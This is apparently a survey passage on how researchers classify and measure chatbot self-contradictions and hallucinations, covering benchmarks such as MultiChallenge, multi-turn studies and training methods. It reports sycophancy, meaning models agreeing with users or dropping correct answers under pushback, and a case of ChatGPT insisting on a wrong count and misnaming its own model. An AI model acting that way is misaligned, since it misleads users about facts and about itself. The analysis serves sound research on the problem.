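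## 2021–2025: sorting contradictions from factual errors

Annotators sometimes disagree because they have different ideas of what a contradictory reply must conflict with: an earlier line, the chatbot's persona, something the user supplied, or the facts of the world. Between 2021 and 2025, researchers proposed several ways of sorting these conflicts. The schemes overlap a good deal and often use the same word for different things.

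### Inside and outside the conversation

Zheng and colleagues divided contradictions in dialogue into two types. An intrinsic contradiction occurs within the conversation, while an extrinsic one is between the conversation and external information, meaning profiles of the speaker, facts about the world (such as when the iPhone came out) and the databases that task-oriented assistants consult. Among earlier datasets, they classified DECODE as intrinsic and KvPI, a Chinese dataset that compares conversations with structured profiles, as extrinsic.

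Sato and colleagues made nearly the same distinction, between the local context and outside facts, and counted personas among the outside facts. Their example of something stated in the context is an opinion.

Zheng and colleagues also used the word "persona", but they meant a subject of conversation, whereas Sato and colleagues meant a source of information outside the dialogue. Zheng and colleagues' annotators labelled each conflict with the history by its topic, which could be the chatbot's attributes, its opinions, its experiences or something unrelated to its persona. For example, a chatbot that says it is in Beijing and then says it is in Shanghai has contradicted its own earlier statement about a persona attribute. Both groups count this as a conflict inside the conversation.

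### Where a persona belongs

Both papers place a written profile outside the conversation, which makes sense because the user usually can't see it. One Persona-Chat chatbot had a profile that listed two cats, but it said in its first reply that it had no pets. Its partner couldn't notice the problem because there was no earlier line for the reply to conflict with. Some personas, such as the speaker vectors of 2016, are lists of numbers rather than text, and nobody can say which sentences a list of numbers contradicts. Contradicting a profile and contradicting an earlier reply also have different remedies. Welleck and colleagues' checker compared replies with the profile, so it could not stop a chatbot from claiming two different jobs if the profile didn't mention work.

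One argument against separating persona contradictions from self-contradictions is that the model receives the persona and the conversation as one sequence of words. When a developer writes a persona into the prompt (the text a model receives before it replies), the persona and the conversation both belong to C, the text that determines the probability of each next word. A model that overlooks "I have two cats" in its profile may be failing in the same way as one that overlooks the same sentence in its own earlier reply. The user may also have written the persona, for instance by asking the chatbot to play a vet with two cats, and then it is part of the conversation by any definition.

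Calling a persona a fact in the world is also odd. The cats don't exist, so a chatbot is literally right when it denies having pets and wrong when it talks about its cats. Whether its answers fit the persona can be checked only against the profile, not against an encyclopedia.

A conflict with an unseen profile is closer to a failure to follow instructions than to a factual error or a self-contradiction. It is not a factual error because the profile is a stipulation, and it is not a self-contradiction because the chatbot has not yet said anything it could contradict. Researchers who want to know why models go wrong have reason to study it together with self-contradiction, but those who want to know what users notice should count it separately, at least until the chatbot mentions its cats in the conversation.

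### The vocabulary of hallucination

As large language models such as ChatGPT came into wide use, researchers increasingly called all these faults hallucinations, meaning plausible output that is false or departs from what the model was given. Earlier work on summarisation and translation had already distinguished intrinsic from extrinsic hallucinations. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) describes intrinsic hallucinations as those that contradict the source text and extrinsic ones as those that a reader cannot verify against it.

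Zheng and colleagues cite the same line of work for their two terms, but they changed the meaning of "extrinsic". For them, an extrinsic fault contradicts something outside the conversation, whereas in the older usage it may be something the source doesn't mention. If a summary of a news report adds that the minister owns a boat, and the report doesn't mention boats, the addition is an extrinsic hallucination in the older sense even if it is true. It would be an extrinsic contradiction in Zheng and colleagues' sense only if some outside record showed that the minister didn't own a boat.

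Summarisers have a source text, but a chatbot answering a general question often has none. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, a survey of the field, therefore sorted hallucinations by what the output conflicts with:

- Input-conflicting output departs from what the user supplied. In their example, a user asks for a summary of a text about "my friend Hill", and the model calls the friend Lucas.
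- Context-conflicting output conflicts with something the model itself generated earlier. A model describing the head of the NBA, the American basketball league, begins with Adam Silver and later writes as if it had been discussing Stern, the previous commissioner.
- Fact-conflicting output conflicts with established knowledge. A model names the wrong mother for Afonso II of Portugal.

The middle type is the closest to self-contradiction, although the Silver and Stern example takes place within a single reply.

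The definition of the third type, fact-conflicting output, has since broadened. An earlier definition, given in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the survey, covers output that is unfaithful to established world knowledge. The 2025 journal version adds output that cannot be verified against such knowledge. Zhang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that others disagree, and say they included all unverifiable content to have a clear standard. The standard is awkward for casual conversation because, read literally, it makes "I do ballet every day" a fact-conflicting hallucination whenever a chatbot says it. The consistent reply in Sato and colleagues' ballet example would then count as a fault, along with the two denials.

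Other researchers soon gave "context-conflicting" different meanings. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025) uses the term for output that contradicts contextual information from the user, which leaves no obvious category for a model that contradicts itself. *Hallucination-aware Optimization for Large Language Model-empowered Communications* (2024) keeps the conflict with the model's own earlier output but describes the conflicting output as factually correct. Under that definition, if a chatbot says Australia's capital is Canberra and later says it is Sydney, the contradiction counts only as a fact-conflicting hallucination because the second answer is false.

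Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, used two main classes instead of three. Factuality hallucinations conflict with real-world facts or invent them. Faithfulness hallucinations depart from the user's input or lack consistency within themselves, and they come in three kinds: instruction inconsistency, context inconsistency and logical inconsistency. "Context" again means what the user provided, so a conflict with the model's own reply from five turns ago fits best under logical inconsistency. That category seems designed for reasoning, however. Its example is a model that solves 2x + 3 = 11, correctly reaches 2x = 8 and then concludes that x = 3. (The survey has a slip of its own here. Its table gives the faulty answer as 3, but the main text gives it as 4, which is the right answer.)

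In *HAD*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) extended this scheme to eleven types, with separate types for contradictions of the input and contradictions within the output. They trained a detector on about 90,000 examples, most of which they made by having GPT-4o insert faults into correct text. The detector found 63% of the contradictions of the input and 71% of those within the output, and it noticeably confused the two types. The distinction is hard to draw in a conversation, even in principle, because the chatbot's earlier replies become part of the input for its next one.

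The table below applies each scheme to the last reply in each of two conversations. In the first, a chatbot says that Australia's capital is Sydney and later says that it is Canberra, without acknowledging the change. In the second, the prompt contains a persona with two dogs, and the chatbot says in its first reply that it has no pets. Where a definition leaves room for doubt, the table gives the nearest fit.

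| Scheme | "Sydney", later "Canberra" | Two dogs in the persona, "no pets" in the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Intrinsic | Extrinsic |
| Sato and colleagues | Conflict with the local context | Conflict with outside facts |
| The older pair, as in *Loki's Dance of Illusions* | Intrinsic, if the first answer counts as source text | Intrinsic, if the persona counts as source text |
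| Zhang, Li and colleagues | Context-conflicting | Input-conflicting |
| *Metamorphic Relations* | No type fits | Input- or context-conflicting |
| *Hallucination-aware Optimization* | Context-conflicting | No clear type |
| Huang and colleagues | Logical inconsistency | Instruction or context inconsistency |
| Xu and colleagues | Contradiction with the input | Contradiction with the input |

The answer "Canberra" is correct, so every label in the middle column refers only to the conflict. The persona case is extrinsic in one scheme and intrinsic in another. A count of "context-conflicting" replies could include the first case, the second or both, so anyone comparing such counts between papers needs to check the definitions first.

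### From a contradiction to an error

When a chatbot makes two conflicting claims about the world, at least one is wrong, though the conflict doesn't show which. If it names three different cities as Australia's only capital, at least two of those answers are wrong, because at most one can be right.

A model can be wrong without contradicting itself, since it can repeat the same error every time. Suppose a model answers a question either correctly or with one particular wrong answer, which it gives with probability p. If someone asks the question twice in separate conversations, so that the second answer does not depend on the first, the two answers conflict with probability 2p(1 − p). The table shows what can be inferred about the first answer when the two conflict and when they agree.

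| Chance of a wrong answer (p) | Chance that the two answers conflict | Chance that the first is wrong, if they conflict | Chance that the first is wrong, if they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 50% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 18% | 50% | 99% |
| 100% | 0% | – | 100% |

When two answers conflict, each is equally likely to be correct, whatever the model's accuracy p. A model that is usually right contradicts itself as often as one that is wrong just as often, so the rate of conflict measures how much a model's answers vary rather than how many are false. Agreement between answers is reassuring only if the model is usually right about that kind of question.

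In *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models*, Mündler and colleagues (2023) used contradictions to find factual errors, since two contradictory sentences cannot both be true. They had a model write a text about some subject. For each sentence, they had the same model write a second sentence on the same point, starting from the same preceding text, and checked whether the two contradicted each other. ChatGPT contradicted itself on 17.7% of sentences. If the false sentence in a pair is equally likely to be the original or the alternative, at least about 9% of the original sentences were false. The true share could be much higher, because the method misses errors that the model makes both times.

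Their detector, which puts the question to a language model, found contradictions with an F1 score of around 80%. They then had the model revise its text to remove the conflicting information. Neither step requires an outside source, which matters because online text could not settle 35.2% of ChatGPT's contradictions. In those cases, a search would have left the sentence unconfirmed, whereas the contradiction shows that the model had no stable answer.

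The 17.7% measures how often the model's sentences conflicted with alternatives that the researchers requested for comparison, not how often it contradicts itself in conversation. Readers of the original text would never see those alternatives, so a text can be consistent throughout and still contain many sentences that the model would contradict if asked to write them again. Mündler and colleagues use "self-contradiction" for a conflict between two things a model might say, but a user who complains that a chatbot has contradicted itself means that two statements in the conversation conflict.

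### Nine context conflicts in 800 replies

To see how common each kind of fault is in real use, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, examined conversations that people had held with 25 language models between April and August 2023. They selected 400 conversations, each with two questions and two replies, and annotators sorted the faulty replies into Zhang, Li and colleagues' three types. Of the 800 replies, 251 (31.4%) were faulty:

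| Type | Replies | Share of faulty replies |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-conflicting | 157 | 62.5% |
| Input-conflicting | 85 | 33.9% |
| Context-conflicting | 9 | 3.6% |

Factual errors were about seventeen times as common as context conflicts. At most eight of the nine context conflicts can be conflicts with an earlier reply, because the one Ren and colleagues use to illustrate the type occurs within a single reply. In that example, the model answers a puzzle about the price of a bat and a ball by setting up the right equation and then changing it while solving it.

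The labelling method probably lowered the number as well. Annotators gave each faulty reply only one type. If a chatbot said "Canberra" and then "Sydney", its second reply would be both fact-conflicting and context-conflicting, and an annotator who labelled it fact-conflicting would leave a contradiction out of the count. Zheng and colleagues' annotators also gave one label per reply, but they followed a fixed order and stopped at the first category that applied. Ren and colleagues describe no such order. They report moderate agreement on whether a reply was faulty (a kappa of 0.591, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), but no figure for agreement on the type. Half of the conversations had only one annotator.

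The biggest limitation is the length of the conversations. Ren and colleagues kept only those with exactly two replies, to make annotation manageable while preserving some context. A first reply has no earlier reply to contradict, so only 400 of the 800 replies could contain a contradiction of this kind, and each could conflict with just one other reply. A conversation with n replies has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of replies, which is 1 pair for two replies, 45 for ten and 435 for thirty. Many of those pairs will concern different topics and are unlikely to conflict, so the risk of contradiction may not grow as fast as the number of pairs. This sample can't be used to measure how fast the risk grows, because every conversation in it has only one pair.

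Short conversations also place few demands on a model's memory. The average question had 20 word fragments and the average reply 134, so a whole conversation came to about 300, and nothing said earlier was ever far back. Ren and colleagues left out groups of conversations about writing stories or code because such output is hard to judge objectively. A long story, however, gives a model many opportunities to contradict itself, such as by changing a character's age or eye colour. Their figures support the claim that factual errors greatly outnumbered contradictions in short exchanges with the models of 2023, but they provide little evidence about conversations of thirty turns.

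The study also tested six language models as judges of the faulty replies. The best F1 score for recognising fact conflicts was 79%, compared with 22% for context conflicts. In the main test, however, the models were given each question and reply without the earlier exchange, so they could not detect a conflict with the earlier reply. Adding the earlier exchange improved some models' results and worsened others', but there were only nine cases in total, too few to conclude much from either change.

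### Dolphins and the letter e

Some sentences are hard to classify under any scheme. "I like fish, especially dolphins" can seem to contradict itself, much as "I like vegetables, especially pork" would. But it seems that way because the listener knows that dolphins are not fish, and a listener who believed they were would find nothing wrong with the sentence.

This suggests a practical test: could someone who doesn't know the answer find the fault from the transcript alone? In the dolphin example they couldn't, so any fault is factual. There may be no fault, because mahi-mahi, a fish that many restaurants serve, is also called dolphin, and a speaker discussing dinner may be right.

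A video from September 2026 is harder to classify. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes how a content creator known as Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many times the letter e occurs in "seventeen". It answered three, then spelled out the word, "S-e-v-e-n-t-e-e-n", and added, "Those are three e's." Husk objected repeatedly, but the chatbot kept to its answer. It once said "Alright", but when Husk asked if that meant it agreed, it said no, the count was still three.

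The number itself is a consistent factual error, like answering "Sydney" every time. The definition in *Hallucination-aware Optimization* would count the case only as a factual error, since it reserves context conflicts for factually correct output. The paper uses a similar case, a wrong count of the letter t in "Artificial Intelligence", as its example of a fact-conflicting hallucination.

But because the chatbot also spelled the word out, it contradicted itself. A listener who didn't know how to spell "seventeen" could count four e's from the transcript alone and know that something was wrong. The conflict even meets the strict logical standard, because that sequence of letters could not contain exactly three e's in any possible world.

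One objection is that the chatbot never said "four". It listed some letters and miscounted them, and people don't usually call an arithmetic slip a self-contradiction. The strict standard is also too broad. A mathematical falsehood cannot be true together with any other statement, so "2 + 2 = 5" literally contradicts every earlier line in a conversation, including "I like tennis". To exclude such cases, the definition has to require that the earlier line contributes to the conflict. The spelling does contribute, since without it a listener who couldn't spell the word would have no reason to doubt the answer. "Those are three e's" is therefore best counted as both a factual error and a self-contradiction, like the step from 2x = 8 to x = 3 made by Huang and colleagues' solver.

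The same video contains a factual error without a contradiction. The chatbot told Husk that it ran on GPT-6. According to Landymore, an OpenAI employee later explained that the voice mode still used an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass questions to a more powerful one but had not done so here. Husk could check the number of e's by listening, but nothing in the conversation could have shown him that the chatbot had named the wrong model.

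## 2023–2026: large language models in long conversations

Ren and colleagues' conversations had only two replies each, but people often talk to a large language model for much longer. Earlier chatbots such as BlenderBot mostly made small talk, while people also use general language models to write code, plan a trip or set up a device. These models' replies can run to hundreds of words, so each one adds many more statements that a later reply can contradict. ChatGPT contradicted itself far less than older chatbots in Sato and colleagues' 2024 comparison, but in later tests even leading models often failed to stay consistent with their earlier replies when the user only asked a follow-up question.

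### A test of self-coherence

*MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, January 2025) contains 273 test conversations. Each has up to ten turns and ends with a user message that the model under test must answer. Fifty test self-coherence, meaning whether the answer fits what the assistant said earlier. The others test whether the model keeps following an instruction from the first turn, remembers facts about the user, or edits the right version of a document.

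In one self-coherence item, the assistant tells a user who is setting up an e-reader to connect it to Wi-Fi and then register it. The user later suggests that, since the e-reader is now connected, the only thing left is to choose a book. Most leading models agreed, contradicting the earlier instruction to register the device.

The user's question here invites a yes, although the user doesn't dispute anything. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues define self-coherence partly as avoiding sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. The category therefore covers both cases where the model overlooks an earlier statement and cases where it is too ready to agree.

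Language models wrote the first drafts of the conversations, with one of six leading models playing the assistant each time. People then edited the drafts and kept only those on which at least three of the six models failed. The table shows how the same six models scored at launch, as judged by human raters.

| Model | Self-coherence | Average of all four categories |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 45.5% | 41.4% |
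| o1-preview | 34.1% | 37.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 25.0% | 14.9% |
| Mistral Large | 20.5% | 14.6% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 13.6% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (August 2024) | 13.6% | 20.0% |

The self-coherence scores all correspond to whole numbers out of 44, so the raters apparently judged 44 conversations rather than 50. If so, Claude's lead over o1-preview is five conversations. The scores don't measure how often the models contradict themselves in normal use. If at least three of the six models fail each item, their average score cannot exceed 50%, however rarely they contradict themselves elsewhere.

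Newer models do much better on the benchmark as a whole. Gupta and Siegel (2026) reported in *MultiChallenge Update* that Gemini 3 Pro was the top model in March 2026, with 65.67%, but they still called self-coherence "stubbornly difficult". On Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge* leaderboard, Muse Spark led in April 2026 with 75.52%. By October 2026, GPT 6.1 Sol was first with 81.95%, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 78.70%.

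These later figures are averages over all four categories, so a model that scored 95% in three of them and 43% in self-coherence would still average 82%. The later figures are also not strictly comparable with the launch scores, because Scale changed the model that judges the answers and revised 54 of the tasks in February 2026.

Sirdeshmukh and colleagues found no visible link between a model's score and the number of turns. The conversations average about 1,230 words, far less than these models can read at once, so the failures cannot be due to earlier turns dropping out of the input.

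### Missing and neglected turns

A model can read only a limited amount of text, so in much longer conversations the software around it may delete the oldest turns or replace them with a summary. Suppose a summary of the ballet conversation records only that the speaker has a sore toe. "I have never done ballet" then does not contradict anything the model can read, although the other person still remembers the ballet. A better model would not solve this, because the information is no longer in the text it receives.

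A model may also have an early turn in its input but make little use of it. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of this in a task where the user supplied new documents at each turn and the model updated a summary with citations. In summaries written at the eighth turn, 20% of the citations were to documents from that turn, but only 8% each were to documents from the second and third turns. An even spread would be about 12% per turn. This is only indirect evidence about contradictions because the neglected text came from the user, but a model that overlooks a document from the second turn may well overlook its own reply from the same turn.

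### Early guesses

Laban and colleagues' main experiment, published in May 2025, tested what happens when a user reveals a task bit by bit. They split 600 instructions for coding, maths and other tasks into small pieces. In one maths problem, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight with his sister. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he needs 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. GPT-4o-mini played the user in most tasks and revealed at most one piece per turn. For comparison, the researchers also gave each model the whole task in a single message, once as the original instruction and once as a list of the pieces.

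Researchers tested 15 models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, o3, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-R1, Command A, Phi-4 and OLMo 2. When the models received the instructions gradually, their scores fell by an average of 39%. When they received the split instructions together as a list, their scores stayed at about 95% of the original level, so splitting the instructions had lost little information.

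The models often answered before they had all the facts. In the coding and maths tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the first full answer came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. This doesn't prove that answering early lowers scores, since models may answer hard and easy tasks at different points.

Another of their experiments is better evidence. At the end of each unsolved conversation, the user repeated all the pieces in one message. GPT-4o then solved 76.6% of the tasks, compared with 90.9% when it received the list without a prior conversation. The final message contained everything the model needed, so neglect of distant turns can't explain the 14-point gap. The earlier conversation, which included the model's own failed attempts, must have made the task harder.

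In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute that the models are at fault. They attribute the drop to a gap between what users intend and what models take them to intend, rather than to a lack of ability. The high scores with the list support their claim that the models have the ability. But a model that guesses missing details has also misjudged what the user wants, so the two explanations overlap.

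Most of the failures are not self-contradictions. Suppose a user tells the model that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and needs 60, and the model answers "three hours". The user then adds that 8 snowballs melt every hour. Jay now gains only 12 an hour, so the correct answer becomes five hours.

| What the model says next | Correct? | Does it contradict itself? |
|---|---|---|
| "With the melting, it takes five hours, not three." | Yes | No, because it withdraws its first answer |
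| "Three hours." | No | No, because it repeats its first answer |
| "He gains 12 an hour, so it takes three hours." | No | Yes, within the reply, because three hours at that rate gives 36 snowballs |
| "Five hours", and two turns later "He'll be ready in three hours." | Only at first | Yes, because the old guess has come back |

Laban and colleagues scored answers for correctness, not consistency, so the 39% figure does not measure how often models contradicted themselves. They did find that models tended to keep parts of earlier attempts. Correct programs averaged 850 characters when the instructions came gradually and 668 when they came all at once. These leftovers could conflict with the rest of a new answer or merely be redundant.

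When the information came gradually, the gap between a model's good and bad runs on the same task also more than doubled. A user who tries the same task in two separate conversations may therefore get incompatible answers, though this is not self-contradiction.

### Erasing a model's own replies

Li, Li and colleagues (September 2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested more directly whether a model's earlier replies cause its later failures. They took finished conversations of the gradual kind, kept all the user's messages, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B.

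In the tasks with a simple right or wrong outcome, the models originally succeeded 1,329 times and failed 595 times. With their replies erased, they turned 303 of the failures into successes (50.9%) and 195 of the successes into failures (14.7%), which raised the success rate from 69% to 75%.

Across all tasks and models, removing the model's earlier replies raised scores by an average of only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores rose by 0.223 in tasks that required calls to software functions but fell by 0.133 in coding, perhaps because an earlier draft of a program is often worth keeping. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.149 lower overall without its replies.

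On 264 conversations, Li and colleagues also tried replacing each reply with "Acknowledged" repeated to the original length. The gain was 0.068, almost the same as the 0.069 from a single "Acknowledged", so shortening the text was not the reason for the gain.

Some of the individual changes are probably due to chance, because a model may answer differently when it tries again. Li and colleagues also edited one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly, and at least one edit helped in 63.7% of them. But they tried about six edits per conversation, which made it more likely that at least one would help by chance. When they repeated 60 of the edits with the largest effects, only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs. Chance is a poor explanation for the higher average in the main experiment, however, because that experiment included successes as well as failures.

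The experiment measured success at tasks. Erasing replies would be a risky way to prevent contradictions, because the user has still read them. If "Acknowledged" replaced the e-reader instructions, the model would have no record of telling the user to register the device. It might then give a sensible answer that contradicts those instructions, as it might if the software had deleted the turn.

### A secret number that may not exist

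A model can also be inconsistent about something it never wrote down. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, March 2026) reports experiments with a version of twenty questions. One model receives ten numbers between 0 and 99 and must secretly pick one, and another model tries to find it by asking yes-or-no questions. A second game uses ten entities, such as animals, instead of numbers.

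After each answer, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model there which candidate it had picked. The original game continued without that question, so the question could not affect later answers. The drift rate is the number of times the named candidate changed, divided by the number of turns.

Suppose the only even numbers on the list are 12, 48 and 90. The model says that its number is even. In the copy made at that point it names 12, and in the next copy it names 48. Its choice has changed, but it has not contradicted itself in the game, since both numbers are even. If it then says that its number is above 50 and denies that it is 90, it has contradicted itself, because no number on the list fits all three answers. A pairwise detector would miss this contradiction because it compares only two answers at a time.

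The table shows the drift rate and the share of games in which a language model judge found a contradiction between the answers. "With reasoning" means the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

| Model | Numbers: drift | Numbers: games with a contradiction | Entities: drift | Entities: games with a contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.4% | 0% | 22.6% | 0% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17.4% | 42.9% | 11.3% | 0% |
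| Seed-1.6 with reasoning | 28.6% | 0% | 11.1% | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 38.5% | 81.0% | 37.7% | 41.5% |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 with reasoning | 54.3% | 28.6% | 27.0% | 7.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% | 12.3% | 2.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 71.2% | 0% | 33.4% | 2.4% |

The table follows the paper's discussion, in which lower contradiction figures are better, although the paper's formula counts games *without* a violation. Judging by the percentages, each model played roughly 20 number games and 40 entity games. With so few games, many of which shared their opening turns, small differences mean little.

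Nearly every game contained at least one change of candidate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a different number every time in the number game. Luo and colleagues describe this as a shifting internal goal. A simpler explanation may be that there was no secret number. Nothing in the text records a choice, so each time the question is asked, the model produces a candidate that seems to fit the conversation so far. On this view, when a model outputs "I've picked a number," it makes a factual error about itself. Luo and colleagues found that models could keep to a target when the context stated it.

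A model's failure to settle on a number is a plausible cause of contradictions, but the two were only loosely connected in the results. GPT-4o drifted slightly more than DeepSeek-v3.1 in the number game, yet it never contradicted itself, while DeepSeek contradicted itself in 81% of games. A model can stay consistent without a fixed number if it checks each new answer against the earlier ones.

Luo and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B, to keep its choice stable. If P1 is the set of probabilities that the model gives the ten candidates when first asked and Pt is the set after turn t, the loss is the sum over all turns of

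α × D(Pt, P1) + β × LCE

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. LCE is the ordinary next-word loss on the model's answers about its choice, and α and β set the weight of each part.

With only the first part, drift fell from 36.8% to 14.0%, but every game still contained a contradiction. The ordinary loss alone reduced drift only to 31.6%, but it cut the share of games with a contradiction from 100% to 14.3%. In this small test, making the hidden choice steadier did not improve the consistency of the answers a user would see.

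### Standing by a mistake

Consistency is a drawback when the first answer was wrong. A model that keeps answering "three hours" after being told about the melting snowballs is consistent, but its answer is useless to the user.

The same problem affects automatic repair. In Wen and colleagues' method, a direct edit generally changes the later statement to fit the earlier one, and a joint edit changes both, along with the lines between them if necessary. If a chatbot has said that Australia's capital is Sydney and is about to say that it is Canberra, a direct edit could replace the right answer with the wrong one. A joint edit could leave both lines correct in a stored transcript, but in a live conversation the user has already read the first, so the chatbot has to withdraw it openly.

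A better repair would find the early mistake and leave the rest alone. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) describes Loci, a system built for this purpose that lists what the assistant has inferred about the user's wishes. In the paper's example, a user wants a flight "Not before 6 p.m.", but the assistant records a preference for flights *before* 6 p.m. and eventually proposes a flight that the user rejects.

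Loci then estimates the probability b(x) that each remaining flight x is the one the user wants. Every inference i gets a score:

ci = the sum of b(x) over all flights x that inference i rules out

Suppose, for illustration, that the flights after 6 p.m. have a combined probability of 0.8. The mistaken inference rules them all out, so its score is 0.8. Another inference, that the user wants a direct flight, might rule out flights with a combined probability of 0.1, so its score would be 0.1. Loci deletes inferences with high scores, asks the user about those with middling scores and keeps those with low scores.

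In tests published in October 2026, Loci needed 46% to 79% fewer additional turns than the best alternative to reach the right answer after a failed proposal. It requires a clear rejection from the user and a limited set of possible goals, which many conversations lack. It detects misunderstandings of the user rather than contradictions, but a model that can identify which assumption to drop should be less likely to defend an old answer.

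### Detecting contradictions with language models

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned four language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters to detect contradictions and tested them on 2,728 dialogues, 1,291 of them contradictory. The detectors appeared to perform very well in this test.

| Model | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 64.1% | 96.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.8% | 97.4% |
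| LLaMA2-7B-chat | 33.6% | 95.2% |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | 49.9% | 96.9% |

ChatGPT wrote the contradictory dialogues, while the consistent ones came from two existing collections, DailyDialog and Wizard of Wikipedia. Wen and colleagues matched the two groups for length and chose similar topics, but a detector could still score highly by recognising ChatGPT's style, without comparing any two lines.

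Nie and colleagues' whole-history detector relied on superficial cues in a similar way. Testing Wen and colleagues' detectors on consistent dialogues written by ChatGPT would show whether they also rely on such cues. Wen and colleagues also trained their models to explain each contradiction, which takes more than recognizing style, but the accuracy figures cover only the yes-or-no label. The contradictory dialogues average 46.5 words, shorter than many single replies from a current model.

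Results from MultiChallenge suggest that detection is much harder in longer conversations. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues first tried using GPT-4o and Claude as judges, giving them the whole conversation and the criteria for passing. On the self-coherence items, the judges agreed with human raters only 31% of the time, below the roughly 50% expected from tossing a coin. The judges probably missed the same conflicts as the models they were judging, and so passed replies that should have failed.

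Agreement rose to 94% when a person wrote, for each item, a yes-or-no question that the judge could answer from the final reply alone. For the e-reader, the question might be "Does the reply tell the user to register the device?" A language model can evidently check for a particular conflict once someone points it out. Finding the conflict in a long conversation is harder, and a detector for ordinary use would have to do it without help.

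### Training for consistency

A model that waits for the facts has fewer early guesses to defend or contradict. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, May 2026) describes a training method that encourages models to wait. The method first trains a model on conversations in which the assistant asks for missing details and answers only when it has them all. This makes the model too hesitant, so a second stage uses the model as its own teacher. One copy receives all the details as a list, while the other receives them turn byturn. Training then moves the second copy's word probabilities for the final answer towards those of the first. In the snowball problem, the model would learn to answer "five hours" after a conversation, as it does after a single message.

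Chen and colleagues tested two Llama models, Qwen2.5-7B, OLMo-2-13B and Phi-4, which have 3 to 14 billion parameters. On maths problems revealed gradually, the trained models reached 92% to 100% of the accuracy they had before training with a single message. This shows that much of the loss Laban and colleagues found is avoidable, at least for small models and school-level maths. Chen and colleagues measured only accuracy, so any effect on contradictions remains untested.

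An August 2026 proposal addresses consistency itself. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that training usually scores each answer separately and so cannot penalise a conflict between two answers. The early chatbots' loss had the same gap. One of the objectives they suggest is to maximise

L + λ × E[φ]

L measures the quality of the individual answers. For a pair of related inputs, φ is 0 if the two answers are consistent and −1 if they are not, and E[φ] is the average of φ. The number λ sets how much consistency counts.

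The first term is necessary because a model can be perfectly consistent while giving wrong answers. Suppose one model, asked for Australia's capital in two different wordings, answers "Canberra" 80% of the time and "Sydney" 20% of the time, independently for each question. Its answers conflict 32% of the time. A second model always answers "Sydney", so its answers never conflict, and it does better on φ alone. If L is the share of correct answers and λ is 1, the first model scores 0.8 − 0.32 = 0.48 and the second scores 0. But if λ is above 2.5, the first model's score falls below 0 and the second model scores higher.

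Pres and colleagues' consistency rule can penalise correct answers. It requires a model to give opposite verdicts on any two statements that contradict each other. In one of their examples, a model learns that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan, so it should judge a statement that contradicts this to be false. The rule works when one of the statements is true, but two contradictory statements can both be false. It would penalise a model for rejecting both "Sydney is Australia's only capital" and "Melbourne is Australia's only capital".

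Most of their examples compare answers to separate inputs, such as the same question from two users with different opinions. The formula could also cover two turns of one conversation, but φ would then have to count an open retraction as consistent. Otherwise, training would penalize models for admitting mistakes.

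## 2023–2026: answers reversed when the user disagrees

Chatbots also withdraw correct statements. Suppose a chatbot says the capital of Australia is Canberra, the user writes, "I don't think that's right", and the chatbot replies, "I apologise, it's Sydney." The apology counts as a retraction, so the chatbot has not contradicted itself.

But the user gave no reason to doubt "Canberra", so nothing justified the change. A contradiction detector that handles retractions properly would not flag the reply, so researchers study these reversals mainly by measuring accuracy. They ask questions with known answers, object to the model's replies and check whether the model changes them.

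### Justified and unjustified changes

A justified correction can look exactly like an unjustified reversal. If a chatbot says Australia's capital is Sydney, the user objects, and the chatbot apologises and says Canberra, the user gets the right answer. But the chatbot may not have had a good reason to change it. A chatbot that changes its answers at random will sometimes land on the right one, and a chatbot that gives way to a convincing forgery had some reason to change even though it ends up wrong. Experiments can check whether the answer improved more easily than whether the model had a good reason to change it.

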